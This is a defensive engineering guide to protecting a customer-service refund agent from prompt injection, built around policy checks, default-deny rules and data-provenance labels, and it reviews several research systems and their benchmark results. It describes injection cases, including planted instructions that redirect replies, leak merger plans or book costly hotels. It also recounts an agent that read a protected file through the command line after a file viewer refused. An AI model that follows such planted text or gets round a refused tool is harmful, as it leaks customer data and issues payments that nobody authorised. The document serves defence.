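| Order lookup to the model | Customer, through delivery notes | Private data enters the session; nothing leaves yet | Low | Read-only account limited to the verified customer |
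| Draft reply to an employee's screen | Customer | Data leaves when the screen loads an image | High | Plain-text display; browser blocks outside addresses |
| Order note to nightly refund script | Customer | Refunds that skip the policy check | High | Remove the script's credential; send its requests through the refund service |
| Saved summary to a later session | Customer, weeks earlier | A later decision rests on planted text | High | Save fixed fields only; keep them marked as untrusted |
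| Log to an outside monitoring service | Customer | Personal data copied to another company | High | Log order numbers in place of email text; restrict access |
| Voucher plugin to gift vouchers | Customer | Vouchers issued without a limit | High | Remove the plugin |

The agent has no shell, browser or connection to other agents. The shop should also record that the agent lacks these, so that a tester can confirm it.

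### Internal screens and records

The employee's screen is easy to forget because a draft shown there has not been sent yet. In May 2026, Willison described the same mistake in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork (*30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*). The agent could email the user's own inbox without approval, presumably because such messages seemed harmless. But the messages could contain outside images, and opening a message could send data to an attacker's server. The control limited who could receive a message without approval, but not what the message could load. Blocking outside images closes that path for any recipient.

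An order note can lead to a payment, though it too looks harmless because writing it moves no money. The nightly script reads the note hours later and issues the payment under its own credential, and the refund tool's log doesn't record it. The developer who wrote the script may not know that an agent now writes the notes. To find paths like this, the team has to list every record the agent can change and ask each record's owner which programs read it.

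### Signs that the inventory is incomplete

The best way to test the inventory is to compare it with what happened. If the payment provider shows 412 refunds in a week and the policy check approved 409, either three refunds took a path that nobody listed or the log is faulty. The same comparison works for sent emails and changed records.

Two people can also compile the list independently. If one finds 12 paths, the other finds 10, and 8 appear on both lists, they have found 14 between them. A standard estimate of the total is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15, so they have probably missed at least one. The true number may well be higher, because the estimate assumes that every path is equally easy to find, and both people tend to miss the obscure ones.

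A single row for "shell" is another warning sign, because a shell can produce many different effects. Willison reports that the file viewer in Google's Antigravity coding tool refused to open a protected file, but the agent read it through the command line. A list of approved addresses is also suspect if it doesn't give an owner and a reason for each entry. Salesforce's list still included an expired domain, which security researchers registered and used to receive customer data in a demonstration. Salesforce corrected the list and added a control on the links its agent could produce.

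A team that copied its grades from the tool suppliers' own descriptions should check those grades. Waghmare and Sufi compared such descriptions with their draft labels for 481 tools and found 118 differences. For 20 tools, the supplier's description implied that no approval was needed, but the draft label required it.

An accurate inventory also goes out of date. Hsu and colleagues attach to each agent's profile a list of changes that make it invalid, including adding a more consequential class of action, delegating work between agents in a new way, removing a critical control, and changing the model in a way that can alter tested behaviour. If the shop has added a tool since its inventory was dated, it should trace the paths again before relying on the table.

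## Building the policy check that every tool call must pass

The inventory shows that a policy check is needed between the refund tool and the payment provider. The tool's narrow version takes only an order number and refunds the full price. If the shop also wants partial refunds, the tool becomes `refund(order_id, amount)`. The model then supplies the amount, which an email can influence, so the check has to test it.

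### One refund from request to record

Alice signs in to her account and reports that the lamp from order 5512, which cost $38, arrived broken. The agent reads her message, looks up the order and outputs a call to refund $38. The shop's software then processes the call in seven steps.

1. Parse the call into a tool name and named arguments. The software rejects a call that has an unknown field, lacks a required one or contains the same field twice.
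2. Put the arguments into canonical form, which is one agreed way of writing each value. "38", "38.0" and "$38.00" all become 3,800 cents. If a value could mean two things, as "200,00" could, the software refuses the call.
3. Attach the customer and the session from the shop's own record of Alice's login. Nothing in the call can supply or change them.
4. Evaluate the rules against the canonical request and the shop's order and payment records.
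5. Allow or deny. Any result other than a clear "allow" counts as a denial.
6. Execute exactly what the rules approved, by building the payment request from the canonical values and discarding the model's original text.
7. Record the request, the customer, the version of the rules, the decision and the payment provider's answer.

Canonical form helps only if the payment code uses it too. Models usually write tool calls in JSON, a text format for structured data, and JSON parsers differ on which copy of a repeated field they keep. If the check used the first amount and the payment code used the last, the check could approve $38 while the shop paid $180. Building the payment from the approved values prevents this mismatch because the model's text is parsed only once.

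*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026), a policy language with a program that enforces it, applies this idea to longer values such as documents. It stores each tool result as a value that cannot change and gives the agent a reference to it, called a handle. When the agent proposes an email, it names handles, and the software fetches the stored values, checks them and passes those same values to the mail tool. The agent therefore can't have a harmless summary checked and then send a private report instead.

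The log also needs protection, because the shop will rely on it after an incident. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) presents ARM, a monitor for tool calls that stores in each log entry a hash (a short fingerprint) of the previous entry. If someone changes an old entry, it no longer matches the hash stored in the next one. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute all the later hashes, so the shop should regularly copy the latest hash to a system with a different administrator.

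### Separating the decision from the enforcement

In security engineering, the policy decision point evaluates the rules, and the policy enforcement point stops or releases the action. In the shop, the enforcement point is the part of the refund service that holds the payment credential. It suspends each request until the decision point allows or denies it. The decision point needs no credential because it only returns a verdict.

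This separation lets the finance manager lower a limit without anyone changing the payment code. It also lets a tester send ten thousand made-up requests to the decision point without moving any money.

In FORGE, which Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) describe in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, code wrapped around the agent's tool calls suspends each call and requests a decision from a separate engine. The engine verifies the caller's credentials itself, so the agent's process can't pass as someone else just by supplying a different identity. In a customer-service test with 32 agents running at once, the median decision took 0.19 milliseconds at the engine and 0.72 milliseconds measured from the agent's side. A model takes far longer than that to choose its next action, so delay is no reason to skip the check.

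The disadvantage of separating the two components is that the connection between them can fail, so the enforcement point has to fail closed. It denies the refund if the answer is malformed, concerns a different request, or doesn't arrive within, say, half a second. The decision point can return a hash of the canonical request with its verdict, so that the enforcement point can detect a mismatched answer by comparing that hash with its own.

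Many agent frameworks let developers attach a policy check as a callback, a function that the framework runs before each tool call. Shivakumar and colleagues warn that a framework defeats the check if it logs the callback's error and then runs the tool anyway. Developers will never notice this failure if they test only permitted calls.

### Where to put the check

The check can sit in three places, and no single place sees everything.

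| Position | What it sees | What it misses | Who can alter it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inside the agent's process | Every call the agent's framework makes, including calls to built-in tools, and the conversation so far | Requests from other programs | Anyone who can change the agent's code or run code in its process |
| A proxy between the agent and its tools | Calls to many tools, in order | Tools built into the agent, and programs that don't use the proxy | The proxy's administrators |
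| The tool's own service | Every request for that effect, whichever program sent it, and the current records | What the agent read or did elsewhere | The service's engineers |

Progent, a system for restricting agents' tool calls, can run in either of the first two positions. Shi, He and colleagues (2025) report that running it as a library inside the agent takes a few lines of code and covers built-in tools. Running it as a proxy requires no change to the agent but leaves those tools unchecked.

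ARM runs as a proxy in a separate process, so the agent cannot reach its rules. Agenra also makes its decisions in a separate process, but its boundary with the agent depends partly on Python objects in the agent's process. Shivakumar and colleagues acknowledge that this boundary does not isolate arbitrary Python code. An agent that can write and run Python in that process needs a stronger boundary.

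OWASP's *Authorization Cheat Sheet*, a guide for application developers, recommends checking permissions on the server or at a gateway. For refunds, the best place for the check is the tool's own service, because it has the order records and also receives requests from the nightly script. A proxy is still useful for rules that span several tools, such as one about what the agent may email after a lookup. Neither check can stop a program that can reach the payment provider directly.

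### A default-deny policy for refunds

The shop's rules for one refund fit on a few lines.

```
decide(request, session):

    ALLOW refund(order_id, amount) when
        order = orders.find(order_id)
        and order.customer == session.customer
        and amount > 0
        and amount <= order.price_paid
        and amount <= 200.00
        and refunds.count(order_id) == 0

    otherwise DENY
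```

The last line makes the policy default-deny. If the order doesn't exist, the database returns an error, or someone adds a new tool without writing a rule for it, no "allow" applies and the check denies the call. OWASP advises developers to configure this default explicitly even when a library already provides it, because a later version may behave differently.

The amount must exceed zero because some payment systems may treat a negative refund as a charge. The card to be refunded doesn't appear, because the refund service takes it from the payment record.

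Three requests from Alice's session show how the conditions work together. Order 5498 is Bob's, for a $60 rug.

| Condition | $38 on order 5512 | $38 on order 5498 | $38 on order 5512, an hour later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The order exists | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It belongs to Alice | Yes | **No** | Yes |
| The amount is above zero | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The amount is within the price paid | Yes | Yes | Yes |
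| The amount is within $200 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No earlier refund exists | Yes | Yes | **No** |
| Decision | Allow | Deny | Deny |

Each refused request fails only one condition, so leaving out either line would have cost the shop $38. The ownership line follows OWASP's advice to check permission for the specific object in every request.

After denying a call, the software also has to return a message to the model. A specific reason helps the agent recover, but it can also disclose information, as Chinaei shows. For example, "That order belongs to another customer" confirms that order 5498 exists. The shop can return the same short message for a missing order and for someone else's order, and log the exact reason.

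Palumbo and colleagues tested rules like these by translating the written policies of two simulated customer-service desks, an airline and a retailer, into several dozen enforceable rules each. The agents also had the written policies in their prompts. Nobody was attacking the agents, but FORGE still refused 153 calls in 1,368 retail trials, 24 of them over where a refund should go. In 108 of the 131 trials with a refusal, the agent went on to complete the task. Overall task success rose from 86.3% to 87.4% for the retailer and from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline, although one of the three models did slightly worse on the airline's tasks. Enforcement can therefore help even when there is no attack, by catching an agent's mistakes before they take effect.

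### Rules that need history

The rule "one refund per order" depends on earlier events and on timing. If the model outputs the same refund twice in one turn, the rules may check both calls before either payment exists, and neither check will find an earlier refund. Models often output several calls at once. In the retail trials, about a fifth of the turns with tool calls contained more than one, although the written policy allowed only one at a time.

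The refund service therefore has to check and reserve in a single database transaction. As it approves the refund, it marks order 5512 as "refund pending". `refunds.count` includes pending refunds, so the duplicate call fails.

The payment provider may also fail to respond, leaving the shop unsure whether Alice has her money. Agenra uses up a permission before the tool runs and doesn't restore it if the tool fails, whereas FORGE's retail rules allow another attempt on the order after a failure. Agenra's approach is safer for payments, because a payment can go through even when the request times out. However, an honest customer has to wait while the shop asks the provider what happened.

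A daily total takes one more condition:

```
        and refunds.total(today) + amount <= 1000.00
```

The transaction must also protect this total, because refunds on two different orders could each fit under the limit but together exceed it. The shop sets its limit below the provider's $2,000 cap so that the cap matters only if the shop's check fails.

A rule such as "no external email after reading private records" is harder, because it connects actions by different tools. FORGE handles it with an event graph, which records every message, tool call and tool result, with an arrow from each event to any later event that may depend on it. The rules are in Datalog, a language from database research in which `x :- y, z` means that x holds if y and z both hold. Evaluating plain Datalog rules on a finite set of facts always finishes and gives one answer, which suits a check that has to answer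 before each action. The email rule could look like this:

```
private(e) :- reads_private_record(e).
private(e) :- depends_on(e, earlier), private(earlier).
deny(a)    :- external_email(a), private(a).
```

The first line marks every event that reads a private record. The second carries the mark forward along the arrows through any number of steps, so a summary of a summary of the record is still marked. The third denies any marked outgoing email. In FORGE, a denial overrides any rule that would allow the same action.

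Palumbo and colleagues tested a version that blocks an external email only if it depends on both sensitive data and untrusted text. In the attack, a document contained a planted instruction to send top-secret merger plans to an outsider. An agent with only a written instruction against leaking sent the plans in all five trials. With the rule enforced, the plans never left in five trials, and a harmless email went out every time. Five trials are too few to establish a precise failure rate, but the rule blocks these emails regardless of how the model responds to the planted instruction.

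In its graph, FORGE treats a model's output as depending on every message the model was given, because nobody can see which ones influenced it. This deliberate caution can add extra arrows that cause unnecessary refusals, but it avoids missing an arrow that would reveal a leak. For the same reason, the engine waits until the graph includes everything a proposed action may depend on before it allows or refuses the action.

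Either version of the email rule would stop the refund agent from doing its job. Every reply to Alice follows a customer message and a lookup of a private order, so FORGE would deny all of them. The shop needs a narrower rule that lets the agent write to the customer whose record it read. That rule requires provenance labels on the data.

FORGE can also add up quantities. In a test with a coding agent, it blocked further edits once the agent had changed more than 1,000 lines without a security scan. But its rule language has no built-in notion of time, so a developer who wants a daily limit has to manage the timestamps. For the refund agent's daily total, an ordinary database query is simpler.

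### Permissions written for each task

The refund agent does one job, so its rules can stay the same. A general assistant may summarise a report and then book a flight, and permissions broad enough for both tasks would be too broad for either. Progent therefore has a language model write the permissions for each task.

A Progent policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids one tool under conditions on its arguments. For Alice's complaint, a rule might allow `refund` only when the order is 5512 and the amount is at most $38. Ordinary code compares every call with the rules. It applies "forbid" rules before "allow" rules, and it blocks a call that matches none of them. A rule can also specify whether the software responds to a refusal by ending the task, asking the user or returning a message to the agent.

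The model writes the initial policy from the user's request, before the agent has read anything an outsider could have written. The model may propose changes during the task. Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that arrived by email. The initial policy allows the agent only to find that email. The list requires reading other emails and posting a summary on Slack, so the model proposes adding those permissions. One of the other emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, and a model fooled by it might propose allowing that too.

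Progent treats additions and removals differently. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of all calls that policy *P* allows. The change from *P* to *P*′ is a narrowing if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

which means that the new policy allows nothing the old one refused. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical conditions can all hold at once, tests this for every possible set of arguments. Progent applies a narrowing automatically. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval. Between approvals, therefore, the agent's permissions can only shrink, even if an attacker controls the model that writes them.

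On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, while the agent completed about as many of its ordinary tasks as before. GPT-4o, an older model, both ran the agent and wrote the policies. When independent researchers later tested Progent with a much weaker model, attacks also succeeded much less often, but the agent completed far fewer of its ordinary tasks while under attack.

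The 1.0% figure comes from a configuration that approved every expansion automatically, which Shi and colleagues chose to represent a careless user. The solver's main safeguard therefore did nothing in the headline test. The result shows that GPT-4o wrote fairly tight policies and that the software enforced them. Attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time when the researchers kept the initial policy fixed throughout the task, and none succeeded when a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion. Only 6% of the proposed changes were expansions, so the reviewer had few decisions to make, but a reviewer in an experiment probably pays closer attention than a busy employee.

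### Should a model write the rules?

Designers largely agree that ordinary code should make the final decision on a tool call. It does so in six of the seven defences that Narisetty and colleagues compared, all of which act outside the model. Designers disagree more over who should write the rules that the code applies.

A model can write a narrow policy for each request in seconds. People can't write a separate policy for every request a general assistant might receive, and a broad permanent policy allows more actions that an attacker could exploit.

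The objection to letting a model write the policy is that the model's mistakes become rules. Narisetty and colleagues say that a model-written policy makes it harder to meet the requirement that people can verify a reference monitor. Progent's solver can prove that a change adds permission to email a stranger, but it can't determine whether the user would want that. For this reason, Palumbo and colleagues keep policy writing out of FORGE's running system. As a result, FORGE doesn't adapt to tasks that its policy writers didn't foresee.

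A model can also draft permanent rules for people to review before anyone uses them. Palumbo and colleagues had a model translate the airline's written policy into Datalog ten times. During development, each translation agreed with a second model's reading of the policy on every recorded decision. On new tasks, however, the translations scored between 0.533 and 1.0, where 1.0 means that every trial succeeded. Only three of the ten matched the researchers' handwritten policy, which scored 1.0.

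The most common fault in the five translations the researchers examined was a rule that required an approved reason for every cancellation, when the airline's policy requires one only if the customer relies on travel insurance. In one case, the recorded decisions included three attempted cancellations, and the second model had judged all of them improper, so a rule that refused every cancellation would have matched the record perfectly. The translator and the judge were also the same underlying model, so they could misread the policy in the same way and still agree.

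A team that uses a model to draft rules should therefore test the draft on both legitimate requests and attacks, and people who know the business should choose the test cases. For the refund agent, drafting with a model saves almost no work, because the whole policy is a handful of conditions. For a general assistant, a reasonable compromise is to have people write the permanent limits and a model write temporary permissions within those limits.

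Progent supports this with fixed policies that take priority over those written for a task. When a fixed policy neither allows nor forbids a call, the task's policy decides. An organisation that wants a firm limit therefore has to write it as a "forbid" rule, because the model can still grant a permission that the fixed policy leaves out.

### What a proof covers

Anderson wanted a check small enough for people to analyse completely, and Agenra takes this further than most. Its core is written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify mathematical proofs about the code. Shivakumar and colleagues prove, for example, that every permitted effect appears on both the user's and the application's permission lists, and that no permission exceeds its quota.

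Those proofs depend on several things that remain outside them.

| What the proofs take for granted | How it could fail for the refund agent |
| --- | --- |
| Python code translates the policy correctly and passes on each call unchanged | A translation error turns a limit of 200 dollars into 200 cents or 20,000 dollars |
| Each tool causes only the effects its developers declared | The refund tool also issues a goodwill voucher |
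| Trusted sources and processing steps do what the shop says they do | The order database contains the wrong owner for an order |
| The software handles one call at a time | Two refunds run together and share one remaining permission |
| The Lean compiler and the surrounding system work correctly | A fault there changes what the verified code does |

In one Agenra experiment, a tool for deleting items in batches declared fewer effects than it caused, and the core allowed a deletion that nobody had listed. The proofs still held because they cover only declared effects. Verification removes mistakes from the core, but a team still has to test everything around it.

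Shivakumar and colleagues also found that adding a permission can break a legitimate task. Suppose the first entry in the shop's list allows one refund on Alice's vase, the second allows one on her lamp, and the software uses the first entry that fits. The agent can refund the lamp and then the vase. If an employee widens the first entry to cover either item, the lamp refund uses up that entry, and the agent can't refund the vase because the second entry covers only the lamp. The change also lets the agent refund the lamp twice.

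Agenra includes a test for such changes. Among 51 policy revisions that the researchers wrote, it certified all 21 that kept every existing workflow possible and none of the 30 that didn't. A certified revision can still be unsafe. In one example, raising the email limit from one to two preserved every workflow but also permitted a second email that the task was meant to forbid. The shop should therefore rerun both its permitted and its forbidden requests whenever anyone changes a rule, even if the change only adds permissions.

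### Common faults and how to spot them

Most faults show up in the log or in the payment provider's records, so the shop can find them without knowing what caused them.

| Fault | How it arises | Sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Argument mismatch | The check and the tool interpret a value differently | The amounts paid differ from the amounts approved |
| Change between check and use | An employee cancels an order, or another refund goes out, after the rules have run | Refunds on cancelled orders; two payments for one order |
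| Permissive default | A new tool has no rule, and the software lets it run | Successful calls for which the log names no rule |
| Error that allows | The framework catches an error from the check and carries on | Payments during an outage of the decision point |
| Rule too broad | The policy limits refunds to $200 but doesn't compare them with the price | Refunds of $150 on a $38 lamp |
| Rule too strict | The policy demands a photograph for every claim, including parcels that never arrived | Employees issue by hand the refunds that the agent should handle |

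A supplier can also cause an argument mismatch by changing a tool long after the shop has tested the check. ARM records a hash of each tool's argument format when the agent first uses the tool, and refuses later calls if the format has changed. This catches a renamed or added field, but not a tool that keeps the same fields and starts interpreting the amount as euros.

Missing values cause a less obvious fault in deny rules. FORGE's rules for one benchmark denied an outgoing message if any of its destinations lacked a trusted source. That rule didn't catch a message with no destination, because there was nothing to check, so Palumbo and colleagues added a second rule to deny such messages. The refund policy avoids this problem because it allows a refund only when every value is present and acceptable.

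A high rate of completed tasks is weak evidence that the rules work. Palumbo and colleagues reviewed the retail trials run without FORGE and found 17 in which the agent violated policy by looking up products before the customer had logged in. The benchmark gave 13 of those trials full marks because its score depended mainly on the final state of the database. The shop should count violations separately from completed tasks.

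### Rules that nobody wrote

The faults in the table all involve existing rules. A missing rule is harder to find because the check behaves exactly as specified.

Agenra's main example is an agent that sends Alice the public parts of a private report. The policy required the text of the email to come from a tool that removes private fields, but it didn't restrict what went into that tool. Text written by an attacker could therefore pass through the tool and reach Alice without violating the policy. Shivakumar and colleagues fixed this by adding a rule about the tool's input, and they say the software can't infer such requirements from anyone's intentions.

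FORGE had a similar gap in a travel task. A user asked for a hotel within a price limit on given dates, and a planted instruction told the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris for the same dates. The policy allowed the booking because the hotel was in the trusted catalogue, the user had asked for a booking, and no rule compared the price with the user's limit. The booking went through in three attacked runs.

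The refund policy also has a gap of this kind. Suppose Alice disputed the $38 payment and her bank has already reversed it. Order 5512 still belongs to her, the amount is within both limits and the shop has issued no refund, so the check approves one and Alice gets her money back twice. The shop should have someone who handles payment disputes regularly review a sample of approved refunds, because that person would probably notice the problem. Reviewing refused requests wouldn't reveal the missing rule.

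## Using the origin of data to decide what an action may do

Rules about tools and arguments can't catch a well-formed request whose contents came from the wrong source. Suppose the refund agent's reply tool accepts any recipient address. Normally the address comes from Alice's account. If her email includes a request to send a copy somewhere else, the agent may output the same kind of call with an equally valid address. The two calls differ only in where the address came from, which isn't recorded in the call.

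For this one tool, the shop could simply compare the recipient with Alice's account, but a personal assistant that writes to dozens of people has no single account to compare against. It needs provenance labels, which are records that software keeps of where each piece of data came from and how far it is trusted. A rule can then require that the recipient of a message come from the user's own request or contacts.

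### Biba's rules and how labels combine

In the 1970s Kenneth Biba set out two rules to protect data from improper modification. A program that reads data of lower integrity than its own drops to the level of that data, and a program may not change anything above its own level. Narisetty and colleagues apply both rules to agents. Once the model has read a stranger's email, the first rule makes its output untrusted, and the second prevents that output from authorising a payment. Data can regain a higher level only through endorsement, in which a trusted person or program vouches for it.

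For this to work, labels have to follow data as the agent copies, summarises and combines it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give every value an integrity label, "trusted" or "untrusted", and a confidentiality label that lists who may read it. If the software computes *z* from *x* and *y*, the label of *z* is the join of the other two, which means the least restrictive label that respects both:

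*ℓ*(*z*) = *ℓ*(*x*) ⊔ *ℓ*(*y*)

Trusted data combined with untrusted data is untrusted. Only people allowed to read both sources may read the combined data. For example, Alice and the shop's staff may read Alice's order, while Bob and the staff may read Bob's. The permitted readers of a text that draws on both orders are {Alice, staff} ∩ {Bob, staff} = {staff}, so the agent may not send it to either customer.

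Like FORGE, the software treats a model's answer as depending on everything in the prompt, so it gives the answer the join of the labels on all the prompt's contents. This is safe but very strict. The refund agent starts every job by reading an email, so everything it did afterwards would be untrusted and every refund would fail. Most practical designs avoid this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions.

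### Planning before reading

The simplest way to stop untrusted data from choosing an agent's actions is to choose them before the agent reads the data. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) calls this plan-then-execute. If a user asks the model to send today's schedule to their boss, the model commits to two calls, one that reads the calendar and one that emails the boss. A malicious calendar entry can't add a third call or change the recipient, because the plan already fixes both.

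The entry can still alter the body of the email. The plan also protects little if its tools are powerful. If a file assistant's plan is limited to searching for and moving files, an injection could still lead it to find sensitive files and move them to a public drive.

Willison's Dual LLM pattern, from 2023, more thoroughly separates planning from reading by using two models. A privileged model has the tools but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. The privileged model might prompt the quarantined one to find the order number in an email. Ordinary software stores the answer under a name such as `order_no`, and the privileged model receives only the name. When it calls the lookup tool with `order_no`, the software fills in the value.

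An injection in the email therefore never reaches the model that could act on it. The injection can still make the quarantined model store a wrong value, such as a stranger's address in place of a colleague's, and the software will pass that value to the planned tool.

### CaMeL and labels on every value

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, closes this gap by tracking where each value came from. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), the privileged model receives only the user's request and tool descriptions, and writes a Python program to do the job. A special interpreter runs the program and calls the quarantined model whenever a step requires reading.

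The interpreter records where each value came from and who may see it. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension of the design, calls these records Sources and Readers. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, written as a Python function, that checks the records of every argument. If the program is about to email a summary of private meeting notes, the policy can refuse any recipient who isn't allowed to read the notes, even if the quarantined model supplied that recipient's address.

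A program can contain branches and loops, so CaMeL can handle more varied tasks than a fixed list of calls can. Untrusted text can influence which branch runs but can't add a new one.

### FIDES, a planner that may look

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, relaxes the separation by hiding a tool result from the planner only if the result's label is more restrictive than the conversation's current label. The planner may open a hidden value, but the conversation then takes on that value's label, and the software refuses later calls that require a trusted context.

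The planner can often avoid this by asking the quarantined model for a limited answer, such as yes or no, or one option from a list. FIDES records the type of answer in the label. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, which is too little to hold an instruction, so a policy can accept it where it would reject free text. For example, if an email may contain a meeting request, the planner first asks whether it does. If the answer is yes, the planner has the quarantined model extract the details into a hidden value, which it then passes to the calendar tool.

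FIDES checks two main policies when the agent calls a tool. A consequential action requires that both the decision to call the tool and the arguments that matter come from trusted data. To send data *d* to a set of recipients *R*, every recipient must be a permitted reader:

*R* ⊆ readers(*d*)

The readers policy alone doesn't prevent prompt injection, but it limits who can receive anything as a result.

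Costa and colleagues ran the AgentDojo attacks with GPT-4o and removed cases that the benchmark misjudged. In the remaining cases, the attacks succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent and 21 times against FIDES with its policies switched off, so hiding the text stopped most of them even without the policies. With the policies on, no attacks succeeded.

### Which tasks suit which pattern

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns and apply them to ten invented applications. CaMeL is an example of code-then-execute.

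| Pattern | How it works | Tasks it suits | What an injection can still do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Action selector | The model picks from a list of fixed actions and never sees their results | Routine customer requests, such as finding the last order | At most, trigger another action on the list |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads anything untrusted | Sending a schedule; querying a database | Change the content of a planned message |
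| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Finding invoices; screening CVs | Change the answer about its own document |
| Dual LLM | The planner handles untrusted values by name only | Email, bookings, software engineering | Corrupt a value that the planner passes on unseen |
| Code-then-execute | The planner writes a program that calls tools and reading models | Email and bookings with several steps | Corrupt a value, unless a policy on its label blocks the call |
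| Context minimisation | Software deletes the user's message before the model writes its answer | Chatbots that answer questions about medicines | Influence the lookup, but not the wording of the answer |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email assistant to lose little from planning in advance, because its choice of actions should rarely depend on what a stranger wrote. Costa and colleagues' classification of AgentDojo tasks supports this for office work, but not for banking or Slack tasks. They found that the right sequence of actions depended on data the agent had yet to read in only 5% of office tasks, but in 44% of banking tasks and 43% of Slack tasks.

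The refund agent is closer to the banking tasks, because whether to pay depends on what the customer says. It can combine two patterns. A quarantined model reads the email and gives restricted answers, as in map-reduce, and those answers select from a short list of actions.

### One refund email with its labels

Alice has two recent orders from the shop, a $38 lamp and a $25 vase. She signs in and complains about the lamp through the contact page, using a template she copied from a website. The template's author had planted a line asking the shop to send the confirmation to another address.

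The agent's job never changes, so the shop's developers can write the plan themselves instead of having a model write one for each email.

```
orders  = recent_orders(session.customer)
choice  = read(message, "Which order?", one of orders)
damaged = read(message, "Does it report damage?", yes or no)

if damaged:
    refund(choice.id, choice.price_paid)

note = write_reply(message, choice)
reply(account.email, note)
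```

The functions `read` and `write_reply` call the quarantined model, which has no tools. Ordinary code does everything else. Every value in this run has the same permitted readers, Alice and the staff, so the table shows only integrity.

| Value | Where it came from | Integrity label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `orders`: lamp and vase | The shop's database, using Alice's login | Trusted |
| `message` | Alice's email, including the template | Untrusted, free text |
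| `choice`: the lamp | A model's reading of the email | Untrusted, limited to two orders |
| `damaged`: yes | A model's reading of the email | Untrusted, limited to yes or no |
| `choice.price_paid`: $38 | The database record of the chosen order | Untrusted, limited to two prices |
| `account.email` | Alice's verified account | Trusted |
| `note` | A model, from the email and the order | Untrusted, free text |
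| The address in the template | The email | Untrusted, free text |

The price comes from the shop's own database, but it isn't labelled "trusted" because the email determined which order the software looked up. The decision to pay also depends on `damaged`, so the refund call carries the label on `damaged` as well.

The shop's refund policy lets untrusted data influence a refund only through a choice among the customer's own orders and a yes-or-no answer. This call meets that condition, so the software passes it to the ordinary refund rules, which allow $38. The reply policy requires a trusted recipient who may read the text. Alice's account address qualifies, so she receives her confirmation. If a faulty plan used the address from the template instead, the software would refuse the reply because the address is untrusted and its owner isn't permitted to read the text.

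The email can lead to only three payment outcomes: a refund for the lamp, a refund for the vase, or no refund. Biba's rules, applied strictly, would not let the email influence a payment at all. By accepting the two restricted answers, the shop has endorsed them in advance, and a false answer can cost the shop no more than the price of an item Alice bought.

The policy protects the body of the reply less well, because it lets untrusted text influence the wording. The template's author might still get a misleading sentence or a link into Alice's confirmation. The software could prevent that by inserting the order number and the amount into a standard message, but such a message couldn't answer her other questions.

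### The cost in tasks and tokens

Narisetty and colleagues report that, with OpenAI's o3, the original CaMeL design solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. Later tests show that the loss in performance varies widely and has two separate causes. The planner has to work without seeing the data, and the policies refuse some legitimate calls.

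Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL with no policies to measure how planning without the data affects the success rate. They used 112 industrial maintenance tasks that an agent splits among four specialist agents. Averaged over five models, CaMeL reduced the success rate by 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average reduction was 13.4 points. Most failures occurred because the right next step became clear only after a tool had returned its result, when the program was already fixed. In some runs, a specialist agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned something similar, and the program continued with its planned steps.

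Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, to measure how much its policies reduce task completion. With GPT-5.2, CaMeL completed 66.7% of the tasks with its policies off and 37.5% with them on. With MiMo-v2.5, the rate fell from 70.8% to 37.5%. The margins of error exceed 20 points, but the drop was large with both models.

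The policies added little measurable security in that test. Five attacks succeeded in 622 completed runs without them, and none in 588 runs with them. The fixed plan already stopped most attacks, because in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed an action that the plan would never contain. But these were the benchmark's standard attacks, and an attacker who knew the plan would concentrate on the other 47 combinations.

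FIDES shows how much of the loss a better design can recover. Costa and colleagues compared it with an ordinary agent, again with GPT-4o and no attacks.

| AgentDojo tasks completed | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent, with policies | FIDES, with policies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
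| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Travel is the exception because the policies allow many of its tools to run after the agent has read untrusted text, and so rarely hinder an ordinary agent. FIDES did worse mainly because GPT-4o handled the hidden values badly. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

Two 2026 successors further reduce the burden of policies. Garby and colleagues built Randori, an agent whose planner can mark, before any untrusted text reaches it, which untrusted values it will need to endorse. With GPT-5.2 and enforcement always on, Randori completed 75% of the banking tasks. Across three models, it stopped all but two of 1,296 attacks. Without the option to endorse, the completion rates of the two models retested fell by 10 to 13 percentage points.

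The other is Prudentia, which adds to FIDES a planner that is given the policies and labels so that it can avoid calls the software would refuse. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, also argue that the usual comparison is unfair. It compares a defended agent that must finish without help with an undefended agent that needs no approval for any action, although many companies require a person to approve consequential actions. They therefore counted the AgentDojo tasks that each agent finished without human intervention. By this measure, labels let an agent do more on its own. With o3-mini, FIDES finished 50.1% of the tasks and Prudentia 59.1%, compared with 24.3% for an agent that needs approval for every consequential action.

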